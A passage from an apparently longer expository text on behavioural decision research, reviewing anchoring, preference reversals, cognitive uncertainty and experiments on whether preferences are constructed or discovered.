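People usually don't contradict themselves, even though their answers depend this much on the question. Ariely and colleagues offered an explanation in 2003. They showed 55 students on a market research course at MIT six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price in dollars. For each product, she said whether she would buy it at that price and then stated the most she would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

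The number, known as an anchor, had nothing to do with the products, but students with high numbers offered far more:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
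| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Even so, more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know how the products ranked but not what each was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

People may have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single cut-off. A student whose number ends in 25 might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so neither range tells her whether to buy. Suppose that, for whatever reason, she agrees to buy the average wine at $25. That answer is arbitrary, but her later answers follow from it by ordinary good sense. The rare wine is better and must be worth more, so she will also buy it at $25. The top prices she then states must both be at least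 $25, with the rare wine's higher.

To rule out the objection that people simply lacked information about the products, Ariely and colleagues turned to an unpleasant noise, which has no market price and which participants could hear before they valued it. In one experiment, 90 students heard the noise and considered whether they would listen again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of three lengths. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. The order of the noises mattered as well:

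| Length of noise | Average price, shortest noise first | Average price, longest noise first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

In each column, students asked for more money to hear longer noises. But at every length, those who began with the shortest noise asked for $1.77 to $1.99 more than those who began with the longest. Their first price, for 100 seconds, was not much lower than the other group's first price, for 600 seconds. They then raised their price for longer noises, while the other group lowered theirs for shorter ones.

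A further experiment, with 44 students, tested whether people treat an anchor as a hint about what a noise is worth. If they do, the order of several anchors should make no difference. The students priced three different but similarly unpleasant noises, and were given a suggested payment before each one. For some, the suggestions were 10, 50 and then 90 cents; for others, the order was reversed. For the last noise, the students who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The first anchor had more influence than the latest one, although it had come with a different noise.

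Practice did not make groups with different anchors converge over nine rounds of pricing, and neither did competition. When 53 students bid against one another in small auctions, the bids within a group grew more alike, but groups anchored at 10 cents and groups anchored at a dollar stayed apart. A market can therefore bring people to agree on a price that is still arbitrary.

The 90 students also ranked the noise against ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and neither the anchor nor the order of the noises affected its rank. This limits the conclusion, because the students may have had a steady sense of how unpleasant the noise was but no settled way to convert that unpleasantness into money.

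### Attempts to repeat the result

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment at UCLA and found a much weaker anchoring effect. In their first version, a computer gave each of 79 students a random number, and the students then named selling prices for six products. The correlation between the number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across the products, and only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. In the original experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. A correlation of 0 means the number and the price are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together exactly.

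The second version asked 78 students for buying prices, as Ariely and colleagues had done. All six correlations between number and price were slightly below zero. Students with numbers under 20 offered $30.70 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with numbers of 80 or more offered $28.31. When Fudenberg and colleagues tried anchors on lotteries, they found no effect.

Sample size is an unlikely explanation. If the true correlation had been 0.32, the lowest in the original, a sample of 79 would have detected it about nine times in ten for any one product. But the experiments differed in other ways. The original took place in a classroom and the replication in a laboratory, the products were different, and the MIT students had learned the pricing rule in class, whereas Fudenberg and colleagues explained it during the session. They accept that these differences might explain the gap,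 but point out that the original finding would then hold only under narrow conditions.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2013), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, present evidence that some anchoring results are fragile. They also argue that the chance that a striking first finding is false depends on the study's power to detect a real effect, how plausible the idea was beforehand, and how many teams were looking for it, as well as on statistical significance. A few independent replications greatly raise the chance that a finding is true.

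Anchors do reliably affect guesses about facts. When Klein and colleagues retested the disease problem in 36 samples, they also retested anchoring on factual questions and found larger effects than in the original studies. The doubts are about whether anchors affect what people will pay. It is no longer safe to claim that a meaningless number can triple the price someone puts on a keyboard, or to infer from that experiment that the students had no values of their own for ordinary products. The reasoning about the two wines still holds, because it requires only that something irrelevant influenced the first answer, however slightly.

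### What lasts and what fades

Ariely and colleagues expect a first answer to persist because people treat it as a precedent. Experience may also make preferences steadier. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) compares two parents buying a pushchair. The first has never bought one and doesn't know whether a heavy model is better because it is stable or worse because it is hard to steer. The second once owned a heavy one and now looks only at light ones. Hoeffler and Ariely suggest that the first parent has to construct a preference and the second has largely stopped doing so.

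In a test of this idea, 39 students each made 12 choices. Each choice was among three microwave ovens drawn from the same six, and afterwards the students rated all six. In the first half of the choices, they picked an oven that they later rated below another on offer 60 per cent of the time. In the second half, they did so 49 per cent of the time. They also chose faster as they went on. The improvement was modest, and the students began close to chance, since picking at random would contradict the later ratings about 67 per cent of the time. The later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, which may have helped the two to agree.

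Feeling sure is a poor guide to how stable a preference is. In another experiment, 84 students prepared for a series of difficult choices between unpleasant noises. Some practised on easy choices, where the two noises were identical except that one paid less, and others on hard choices with trade-offs. When both groups then faced the same difficult choices, those who had practised on easy ones were surer of their preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that these students were also less consistent, but the total number of inconsistent choices did not differ significantly between the groups.

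Simon and colleagues' results point the other way. They measured the students' ratings again after the job decision, once the students had read that both firms had moved out of state. They also ran a second experiment, in which 82 students made the same decision and another between firms called Grand Value and Zacks. The table gives the score for how strongly the ratings favoured the job that a student chose:

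| Decision | Before the offers | At the decision | After a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splendor or Bonnie's Best (28 students) | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 (one week) |
| Splendor or Bonnie's Best (82 students) | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 (within 15 minutes) |
| Grand Value or Zacks (the same 82) | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 (10 minutes) |

Simon and colleagues conclude that constructed preferences fade, which frees people to decide differently next time. They suggest that this is why a coat that seemed irresistible in the shop can end up unworn in a wardrobe. The first and last rows support this conclusion, but the middle row doesn't, because the 63 per cent who chose Bonnie's Best still favoured it strongly after the delay. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, though they note that the effect of the same choice on the ratings had disappeared after a week. The importance weights returned less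 fully to their starting levels. A week after the decision, the students still gave a weight of only 4.75 to the aspects on which their chosen job was worse, against 5.7 at the start. With 28 students, the remaining difference could be noise.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in what people could learn. Simon and colleagues' students already had opinions about commutes and salaries, and they made one imaginary decision that they had no reason to revisit. Hoeffler and Ariely gave people repeated choices with the same trade-offs, and in their noise experiment people experienced the results. Simon and colleagues themselves expect lasting effects when a situation is new or when a decision keeps coming back, as when a driver regrets her choice of car each time she buys petrol.

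Answering a question can also change people's later behavior without their noticing. Weber and Johnson cite research by Morwitz and colleagues in which answering one question about whether they intended to buy a personal computer raised people's purchases by about a third over the following months. People in such studies typically don't remember the question, so a conscious wish to be consistent can't explain the effect.

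This makes it hard to tell from a person's later answers how she arrived at the first. A student whose prices followed either column of the noise table would pass any test of consistency, including being asked again, and so would a student who had known her price all along. Buying behaviour in a market is no better evidence. Ariely and colleagues cite Gary Becker's 1962 observation that even consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would together buy less of a good as its price rose. Ariely and colleagues could detect the arbitrary part only by giving different people different starting points and comparing their answers.

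## The case that preferences exist before the question

Inconsistent answers do not show that a person had no preference before she was asked. She may know what she wants but report it badly because the question is new to her, hard to work out or easy to misread. Economists who defend this view have relied most on experiments in which people answer repeatedly and lose money when their answers conflict.

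### Learning what one wants

Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to make preference reversals disappear, put forward the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He held that people have preferences but must discover them, much as they discover other facts about their surroundings. Someone facing a new kind of task acts partly on impulse and makes many mistakes. With practice, feedback and something at stake, her choices come closer to those that serve her best. With still more experience, she also takes into account that other people are choosing sensibly.

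On this hypothesis, most of the experiments on reversals tested people before they had experience with the task. A student's first price for an unusual bet shows how beginners behave. Plott points out that economists study individuals mainly to understand markets, committees and other groups. A mistake that traders stop making with experience matters little for that purpose.

The hypothesis is easy to confuse with the constructive view, because both predict that experience makes people consistent. The parent who once owned a heavy pushchair now looks only at light ones. If she discovered this preference, other experience with pushchairs would have led her to it too. If she constructed it, a different first pushchair might have left her with a different preference. To separate the two views, an experimenter has to give people different practice and see whether they end up with the same preferences.

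In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice. He argues that economists keep it because no other theory or principle accomplishes as much. It underlies successful models of bidding and speculation, and economists have used it to design new institutions. According to Slovic, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1991 that economists reacted to preference reversals as they did because they were reluctant to give up a single theory that both describes choice and defines rational choice, a reluctance he thought hard to defend.

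### Reversals in markets

Trading alone does not remove reversals. Knez and Smith let participants trade bets in an experimental market in 1986 and still observed reversals. But when Chu and Chu ran a money pump in 1990 on participants whose choices and prices conflicted, reversals subsided after a few trades. Cox and Grether ran auctions in which participants priced the same bets five times and learned the market price after each round. The usual reversals appeared at first, but by the last round choices and prices generally agreed.

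Some evidence from outside the laboratory also supports this view. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports-card show one of two souvenirs and offered to swap it for the other. Because the souvenirs were assigned at random, about half should have wanted to swap. Only about a quarter of the ordinary visitors did, which illustrates the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. But nearly half of the professional dealers swapped. Dealers may be unusual to begin with, but ordinary collectors who traded often also behaved much more like dealers than those who seldom traded.

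These results show that reversals are not a fixed feature of human choice. It is harder to say what the participants learned. The money-pump player priced the P bet at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14. She can stop her losses by cutting her price for the $ bet to 7, raising her price for the P bet to 15, or deciding that she would rather play the $ bet. She loses chips because her answers conflict, and changing any one of them works equally well. A player with no preference between the bets could therefore stop her losses as easily as one who had finally recognised her own preference.

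In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden contrasted a market that helps people refine their answers, as Plott supposed, with one that shapes those answers by giving people a price to copy. Participants in their repeated auctions tended to move their bids towards the last market price. That price reflects other people's willingness to gamble, which is no evidence about one's own. The same copying could explain why bids converged only within each group in the anchoring auctions that Ariely and colleagues ran.

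*Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies — and Creates New Ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports that the usual reversals declined in its markets. Under some conditions, though, the opposite kind replaced them, and people chose the $ bet but put the higher price on the P bet. If experience only removed mistakes, it should not have produced a new pattern of conflict. One possible reason for the new pattern is that a $ bet loses most of the time, so after a few rounds people fear it more than its odds justify.

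Markets therefore seem to teach people to be consistent, but it is unclear whether they teach people what they want. They also help only with repeated decisions. A patient choosing between surgery and radiation usually decides once and never learns how the other treatment would have gone.

### Preferences that wait for an option

Itamar Simonson, who had worked with Shafir and Tversky on how reasons shape choice, argued in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008) that his field had overstated the case for constructed preferences. He accepted that context often influences choice, but he thought much of the evidence reflects a narrower problem, which is that people find it hard to judge how good an attribute is in absolute terms, or how much of one attribute to give up for another, and so rely on whatever comparison the situation offers.

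He proposed that people also have inherent preferences, stable components of preference that exist before any test of them. Some are dormant. He immediately liked the pillow in his title, and he interpreted his reaction as the awakening of a preference he had not known about. He also gave the example of the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive controller, which someone could have been disposed to love before it existed.

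Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agreed, but preferred the term "disposition". In their view, nobody has an inherent preference for a motion-sensitive controller they have never encountered. Someone may be disposed to like lifelike games, and this disposition becomes a preference for the controller when they come across it. Similarly, a child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet things, and will prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both.

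They also used some of the constructive view's own evidence against it. Suppose someone is torn between a small flat near work and a large one further out. An agent adds a decoy, a flat as small as the near one but with a slightly longer commute. In experiments, adding such a decoy leads more people to choose the near flat, because it is clearly better than another option. But the decoy can help only if the person already prefers a shorter commute to a longer one. She already had a ranking on each attribute, and the decoy changed only how she traded commuting time against space. This matches Simonson's suggestion that preferences about attributes are mostly ordinal, meaning that people know which direction is better without knowing how much better. It also fits the students who always valued the rare wine above the average one but had no firm price for either.

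In 1993, Tversky and Simonson had written down a model with room for both kinds of influence. The value of an option x in a set of options S is

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S).

Here v(x) is what the option is worth to the person regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is how much the other options add to or subtract from that worth, and θ is the weight of context. If θ is zero, she has the fixed utilities of standard theory. The larger θ is, the more her choice depends on what else is on offer.

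Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan took another route in 2004, using models where context transforms the underlying values instead of adding to them. They wanted to capture the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of the range. In a simplified version, three laptops have fixed values for speed and lightness that add up to the same total. Each laptop's score on an attribute is the square root of its advantage over the worst laptop on that attribute. Square roots shrink large advantages more than small ones, so the middle laptop's two moderate advantages beat one big one.

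| Laptop | Speed | Lightness | Total | Score when only B and C are on offer | Score when all three are on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | – | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

Laptops B and C tie until laptop A is added, and then B wins. An observer would see a preference for B that depends on a laptop nobody buys, although the values placed on speed and lightness have not changed. If people choose in roughly this way, a researcher who observes enough choices can infer the stable values.

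Kivetz and colleagues admit that such a model reproduces the results of a decision without necessarily describing how anyone makes it. A good fit does not establish that anyone has the stable values. They also concede that it is currently difficult to test whether an inherent preference drove a particular choice. Simonson may always have been disposed to like that pillow, or something in the shop that he did not notice may have made it attractive.

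Bettman, Luce and Payne, who had done much to develop the constructive view, replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008). They argued that their theory allows for stable preferences and that the existing literature already covered them. They had written in 1998 that people hold firm preferences about some objects. They found the idea of an inherent preference unclear, and thought it more useful to study the conditions under which preferences become stable.

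Their stronger objection to the idea of a dormant preference is that construction can affect how much people enjoy a thing, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. Simonson's argument works only if experiencing an option tests it fairly against a taste the person already had. If a guest sleeps well on a pillow partly because the hotel is expensive, her pleasure is real but would not have been the same at home, so it cannot show what she was disposed to like all along.

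### When the question is hard

Newer work in economics assumes that preferences already exist and attributes inconsistent answers to the difficulty of the task. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked participants what various bets were worth to them. After each answer, participants said how certain they were, in per cent, that the bet's true worth to them was close to the amount they had given. Enke and Graeber call a lack of this certainty cognitive uncertainty.

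Participants who were less certain responded less to the probabilities. They overvalued long shots and undervalued near-certain wins, as if their answers were drawn towards the middle. When Enke and Graeber made the problems more complex, participants became less certain and the pull towards the middle grew stronger. The same pattern appeared when people updated their beliefs on new evidence and when they forecast economic variables, where risk preferences could not explain it.

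A simple formula describes the pull:

stated value = λ × (value on full reflection) + (1 − λ) × (default).

The default is an intermediate answer that people fall back on when they are unsure. The weight on their considered answer, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and falls as uncertainty rises. Suppose the prize is $20, the default is $10, λ is 0.8, and a person would on reflection value any bet at its average payoff. A 10 per cent chance of winning is worth $2 to her, but she states 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = $3.60. A 90 per cent chance is worth $18, but she states $16.40. She seems to seek risk when the chance of winning is low and avoid it when the chance is high, though on reflection she is neutral towards risk.

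A pull towards the middle could explain reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that errors equally likely to favour either bet could not, but this pull raises the price of a long shot and lowers the price of a safe bet. To fit the students' prices, it would have to be much stronger for the $ bets than for the P bets. That is plausible, because a 33 per cent chance of $16 is harder to think about than a 99 per cent chance of $4.

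These experiments do not show, however, that the value on full reflection exists. The question about certainty, which is how close an answer comes to the bet's true worth, presupposes that it does. A participant with no such value could also report being unsure, and might also give a middling answer.

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Ryan Oprea studied a setting where what people want is not in doubt. Participants valued lotteries and also what he called mirrors, which look like lotteries but carry no risk. For example, if ten of 100 boxes hold $25 each and the rest are empty, the lottery pays whatever is in one box drawn at random, and the mirror pays the average of all the boxes. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value that mirror at exactly $2.50.

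Participants overvalued mirrors that corresponded to long shots and undervalued those that corresponded to likely wins, often as strongly as they did with the lotteries. Those who misjudged the mirrors most also tended to show the strongest anomalies with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes in handling a complicated object. The participants all had a settled preference for more money over less, yet they gave answers that a psychologist might have read as signs of constructed preferences.

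Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues disputed this in a 2025 comment on the article. They reported that about 75 per cent of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong, and that those who made no such mistakes typically valued the mirrors correctly but still showed the familiar pattern with lotteries. Many of the others may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. A defender of Oprea can argue that people who answer every comprehension question correctly are also the least troubled by complexity, so looking only at them removes its effect by design. But that does not explain why these participants still treated lotteries differently from sure sums. On present evidence, complexity explains some of the odd valuations, and the rest look like a real response to risk.

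Oprea may be right about his own tasks, but a mirror has a correct price, and most of the questions that concern defenders of the constructive view have no correct answer. An economist can calculate how far someone misjudged a mirror worth $2.50, but no one can calculate how far she misjudged the value of a human life when she filled in the missing cost of a road safety programme.

### Traits that last

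If preferences exist before anyone asks about them, they should still be there months later. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues tested this for risk in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017). They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of three kinds: questionnaires on willingness to take risks, behavioural tasks with real money, and reports of how often they did risky things such as smoking. Six months later, 109 of them repeated the measures.

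Frey and his co-authors found that a single general factor could summarise much of what the questionnaire answers had in common, comparable to the general factor that psychologists find across intelligence tests. The factor extended to reports of actual risky activities, and people's scores on it were highly stable over the six months. The behavioural tasks, however, correlated only weakly with the questionnaires, and a person's result on a task was a poor predictor of her result on the same task six months later.

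This is the most encouraging evidence in the section for the view that preferences exist before the question, and it counts against economists' long habit of trusting what people do with money over what they say about themselves. Most of the evidence on reversals came from gambles, which belong to the family of measures that turned out to be unstable. If laboratory bets are a poor measure of attitudes to risk, conflicting answers about bets are weak evidence on whether people have such attitudes.

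Stable questionnaire scores can have other explanations, though. People may remember how they see themselves and repeat it. The link with risky activities is also less independent as evidence than it looks, because people reported those activities themselves. And a general willingness to take risks does not settle a particular choice, since two equally cautious patients can disagree about whether an operation or a long course of drugs is the cautious option.

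### Answers people have and answers they derive

Baruch Fischhoff took a position between the two camps in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). One extreme is the assumption that people have articulated values, meaning that they already have an answer to almost any question an investigator might ask. The other is the assumption that they have only basic values, such as a concern for health or fairness, and must work out an answer to each specific question from those. He thought most cases lie in between, with people holding firm views on parts of a question and none on the rest.

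Fischhoff had been moving towards this for some time. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter he, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, called it an "article of faith" among students of judgement that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can draw out. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) starts from the opposite observation, that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people must build specific preferences from more basic ones.

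In Fischhoff's *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2006), deriving a value is only one of four steps in answering a question. Someone has to specify the question, and the person answering has to understand its terms, derive a value for it from her general values, and express that value in a form others can use. Any of these steps can produce conflicting answers. When a student prices the $ bet too high because the answer has to be in dollars, the problem may lie entirely in the last step.

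Misunderstanding can also make a sound preference look unstable. Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, in *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, describe how people fill in details that a short survey question omits and ignore some of the many details in a real-life choice. People who misread or distrust an offer may evaluate a different offer from the one the researcher had in mind. A villager who says she would pay nothing for a cleaner river may care about the river but doubt that the money would reach it. Two wordings that seem equivalent to the researcher can therefore get different answers that are both accurate.

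Fischhoff's 1991 article lists features of a topic that make articulated values likely. The table pairs several of them with their opposites.

| Feature of the question | The person probably has an answer | The person probably has to derive one |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | She has met the issue herself and had time to think | It is new to her |
| Stakes | The result affects her, so she has had reason to think | Little has depended on her view |
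| Public discussion | She has heard and tried out opinions | She has not heard others discuss it |
| Consequences | Few, similar in kind, and known from experience | Many, hard to compare, and never experienced |
| Certainty | She knows what will follow | The outcomes are a matter of odds |
| Roles | She answers as one kind of person | She answers as, say, both a parent and a taxpayer |
| Wording | The question comes in its usual form | The form is strange to her |

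An experiment that Slovic describes falls near the middle of this range. In 1993, Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between an improvement in air quality and an upgraded computer, and to say how much money each was worth to them. Forty-one per cent of respondents chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Slovic suggests that people could give nobler reasons for choosing the air, while the computer gave them a strong cue to its price. They very likely cared about the air before anyone asked, but they had no practice in pricing it because they had never had to buy it.

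An investigator who assumes articulated values where people have only basic ones may record a passing response to her wording as a considered view. If she assumes that people need help where they already have an answer, she may talk them out of it with her explanations and prompts. A single decision may call for asking directly about one part and offering help with another. A woman choosing a treatment may have known for years that she would rather be alert than free of pain, but never have considered how many months of life she would give up to stay alert.

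## What conflicting answers prove and what can still be inferred from them

Two conflicting answers from one person do not establish whether that person had a view beforehand. Suppose a patient picks surgery when her doctor tells her that 90 in 100 patients survive the operation, and radiation when he tells her that 10 in 100 die from it. She would have answered the same way both times if she already preferred one treatment, reported that preference accurately each time, and was offered the same options under both descriptions. Because her answers differ, at least one of these conditions failed, but the answers don't show which.

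Unless the patient ranked the options exactly equal, her conflicting answers prove only that no single ranking produced them all. Concluding that she had no preference, or that she had one and reported it badly, requires a further assumption.

### Four explanations

The patient may have had no preference. Perhaps she had never thought about treatments, and her answer came from whatever the doctor's wording brought to mind. Pollsters call such a response a non-attitude.

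Her preference may instead be incomplete. She would take either treatment over none, but has never ranked the two against each other. This differs from a tie, which any small improvement in either treatment would break. If she has no ranking, moving the surgeon to a hospital nearer her home may leave her as undecided as before, and the doctor's wording can still sway her either way.

She may also have a real preference but report it with bias. For example, she may prefer radiation but say she prefers surgery because the word "survive" distracts her from the risk of the operation. Economists who attribute odd answers to noise or complexity have this kind of case in mind.

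Finally, the wording may give the patient a relevant reason to answer differently. A doctor who talks about survivors may be hinting that he would have the operation himself. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson reported in 2003 that people were more likely to call a half-filled glass "half empty" if it had started out full, so a listener can learn something from a speaker's choice of words. The patient may also care about an outcome the investigator didn't list, such as how she would feel after turning down a safer treatment. In either case the two questions differ in a way that matters to her, so she has not contradicted herself.

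Further observations could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to see |
|---|---|
| No preference | Wording moves her on nearly every comparison between treatments. If she thinks it over at length, her conclusion depends on which wording she heard first. |
| Incomplete preference | Wording moves her on some comparisons and not on others. Where it does, a small improvement to one option does not settle the matter. |
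| Real preference, reported with bias | She makes the same error on tasks that have a right answer. Once the cause is gone, she reaches the same conclusion whichever wording came first. |
| Relevant reason | She keeps both answers after seeing that the outcomes match, and can say why. Her answers agree once the reason is gone, for example when she learns that a computer picked the doctor's wording at random. |

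The explanations can also hold for different people in one experiment, or for one person about different choices.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed students to reconsider their preference reversals, and most changed their answers, perhaps only to satisfy the interviewer. Later researchers have therefore tried to point out people's inconsistencies more neutrally.

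In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball had 596 Cornell students make 37 hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same few investment plans in seven forms. One form, for example, showed a plan as a two-stage gamble with a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and another combined the stages into a single gamble with outcomes at 25 per cent. Expected utility theory requires the same choice in both.

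A computer then showed each conflicting pair of choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to differ or whether they should be the same. A student could change either choice, keep both, or swap them. If a student's choices formed a cycle, the computer asked her to rank the options or tick a box to decline. To test whether simply being asked made students change their choices, the experimenters also showed them pairs that already agreed. Of the 596 students, 237 repeated the whole procedure two to four weeks later. These students made 46 per cent of the conflicting pairs they saw consistent, but changed only 1.9 per cent of the matching ones.

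| Conflicts among the 237, as a share of those possible | First answers | End of the second session |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts between forms | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Two-stage gamble against the equivalent single gamble | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choice that depends on an option already given up | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Choices that run in a circle | 38.1% | 5.3% |

The matching pairs show that students didn't change their answers merely because someone asked twice. But those pairs contained no conflict, so students may still have changed their answers because someone had pointed one out.

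The third row is the exception. Some students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment depending on whether they had given up a sure sum to reach that choice. Reconsidering did not reduce these conflicts, so the students plausibly had a relevant reason for them. Benjamin and colleagues tested one possible reason, that people measure their later prospects against the sum they gave up. Their version of this idea implies that such people should take more risks, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so if they had a reason, it was not the same for all of them.

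The experimenters also offered a list of possible reasons for each decision. When students changed a choice, they said they had made a mistake 45.7 per cent of the time, and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted 38.4 per cent of the time. When they kept conflicting choices, they usually said that the situations were different enough (56.8 per cent) or that some of the options were equally good (24.9 per cent). When they declined to rank options they had chosen in a circle, their most common reason was that they didn't know which they preferred (45.6 per cent), which was three times as common as saying the options were equally good. Students with incomplete preferences would be expected to say they didn't know, but tired students might say so too. Each of the four explanations fits some of the replies.

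Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people in advance which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, looked at six rules of rational choice, such as transitivity. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make the choice themselves, with real money at stake. About 85 per cent let the rule choose. To check that participants weren't simply accepting any rule they were offered, the experimenters mixed in reversed versions, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". Only about one participant in ten accepted these.

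Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. Participants who had accepted a rule later broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could have been chance. The experimenters then showed participants each case where their chosen gambles conflicted with a rule they had accepted, and let them change either or neither. They later repeated the exercise online with 500 people, using only independence, one of the assumptions of expected utility theory.

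| Rule in conflict with the person's choices | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the gambles to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Reversed rules, laboratory | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47 per cent as mistaken choices. They define a mistake as breaking a rule that the person would have kept had she known she was breaking it. The laboratory results support this reading, because people gave up their own choices much more readily to follow a standard rule than to follow a reversed one.

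The online results weaken the case for treating revised choices as evidence of what people want. People who had accepted reversed independence, which makes no sense as a principle, changed their gambles to fit it as often as others did to fit independence itself. Those who accepted the reversed rule tended to do worse on comprehension questions, so confusion probably explains part of this. Still, a person can evidently bring her choices into line with a rule without getting any closer to what she wants.

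### Whether revision finds a preference or builds one

Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake by reference to the rule, so their definition applies equally to someone who had no preference between the gambles. If a person's choices run in a circle, transitivity requires her to change one of them but doesn't determine which. Nielsen and Rehbeck leave open whether she changes the one she got wrong or picks any of them because she likes her choices to agree. One of their online participants seems to have used the rule to make up his mind. He wrote that the gambles on which he had broken it were the ones he had found hardest, and that he "ended up switching them all back to what the rule would pick for me".

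Benjamin and colleagues have better evidence on this point because they ran two sessions. If students had removed their conflicts arbitrarily, their final choices in the two sessions would have agreed no better than their first ones. The share of choices that matched across sessions rose from 68.1 per cent for the first answers to 72.2 per cent for the final ones. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, it rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. These gains are small, but the overall rise is too large to be due to chance.

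These results fit the idea that the students were getting closer to a preference they already had. They also fit the idea that the students built a preference in the first session and remembered the gist of it in the second. Since both sessions used the same procedure, any influence it had would have pushed the students the same way twice.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in the students' choices was error, and found that reconsideration cut the variance of the errors by about 70 per cent without changing average caution about risk. This is what one would expect if the students had settled preferences and were reporting them more accurately. But the calculation assumes that each student's choices reflect a preference that satisfies expected utility theory, plus random error, so anything else the students were doing would also count as error. The raw choices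 did shift slightly towards the riskier options.

Students explained almost four in ten of the changes by saying that the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think that deliberation helped these students understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, the reply means that the questions altered their preferences.

Other ways of making people think again give less clear results. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against independence, and on average people thought the arguments against it were better. Two teams asked people to write down their reasons before choosing in the disease problem. The difference between the wordings disappeared in Miller and Fagley's single experiment in 1991, but only shrank in Sieck and Yates's experiments in 1997. Reflection generally reduces the influence of the frame, but what people conclude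 seems to depend on what the experimenter gives them to reflect on.

As with market experience, the more direct test would send similar people down different routes and see whether they reach the same preferences. One group might read the case for safety first and another the case for risk, with each group reading the other case later.

### Whether a steadier answer is a truer one

Another way to look for a real preference is to use the method of asking that is least sensitive to the frame. A study in *Management Science*, *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, compared choosing with naming a price across 22 experiments. In one of them, 802 Americans considered two flats. Flat A was 475 square feet and a 5-minute walk from work. Flat B was 650 square feet and 15 minutes away. Some participants also saw a decoy of 700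 square feet, 35 minutes away, which makes flat B look like a good compromise. Others compared flats by the distance to the supermarket and to work instead. The table shows the share who preferred flat B, either by choosing it or by offering a higher rent for it.

| Features of the flats | Choosing, without decoy | Choosing, with decoy | Naming a rent, without decoy | Naming a rent, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
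| Size and walk to work | 51% | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Distance to supermarket and to work | 48% | 64% | 47% | 61% |

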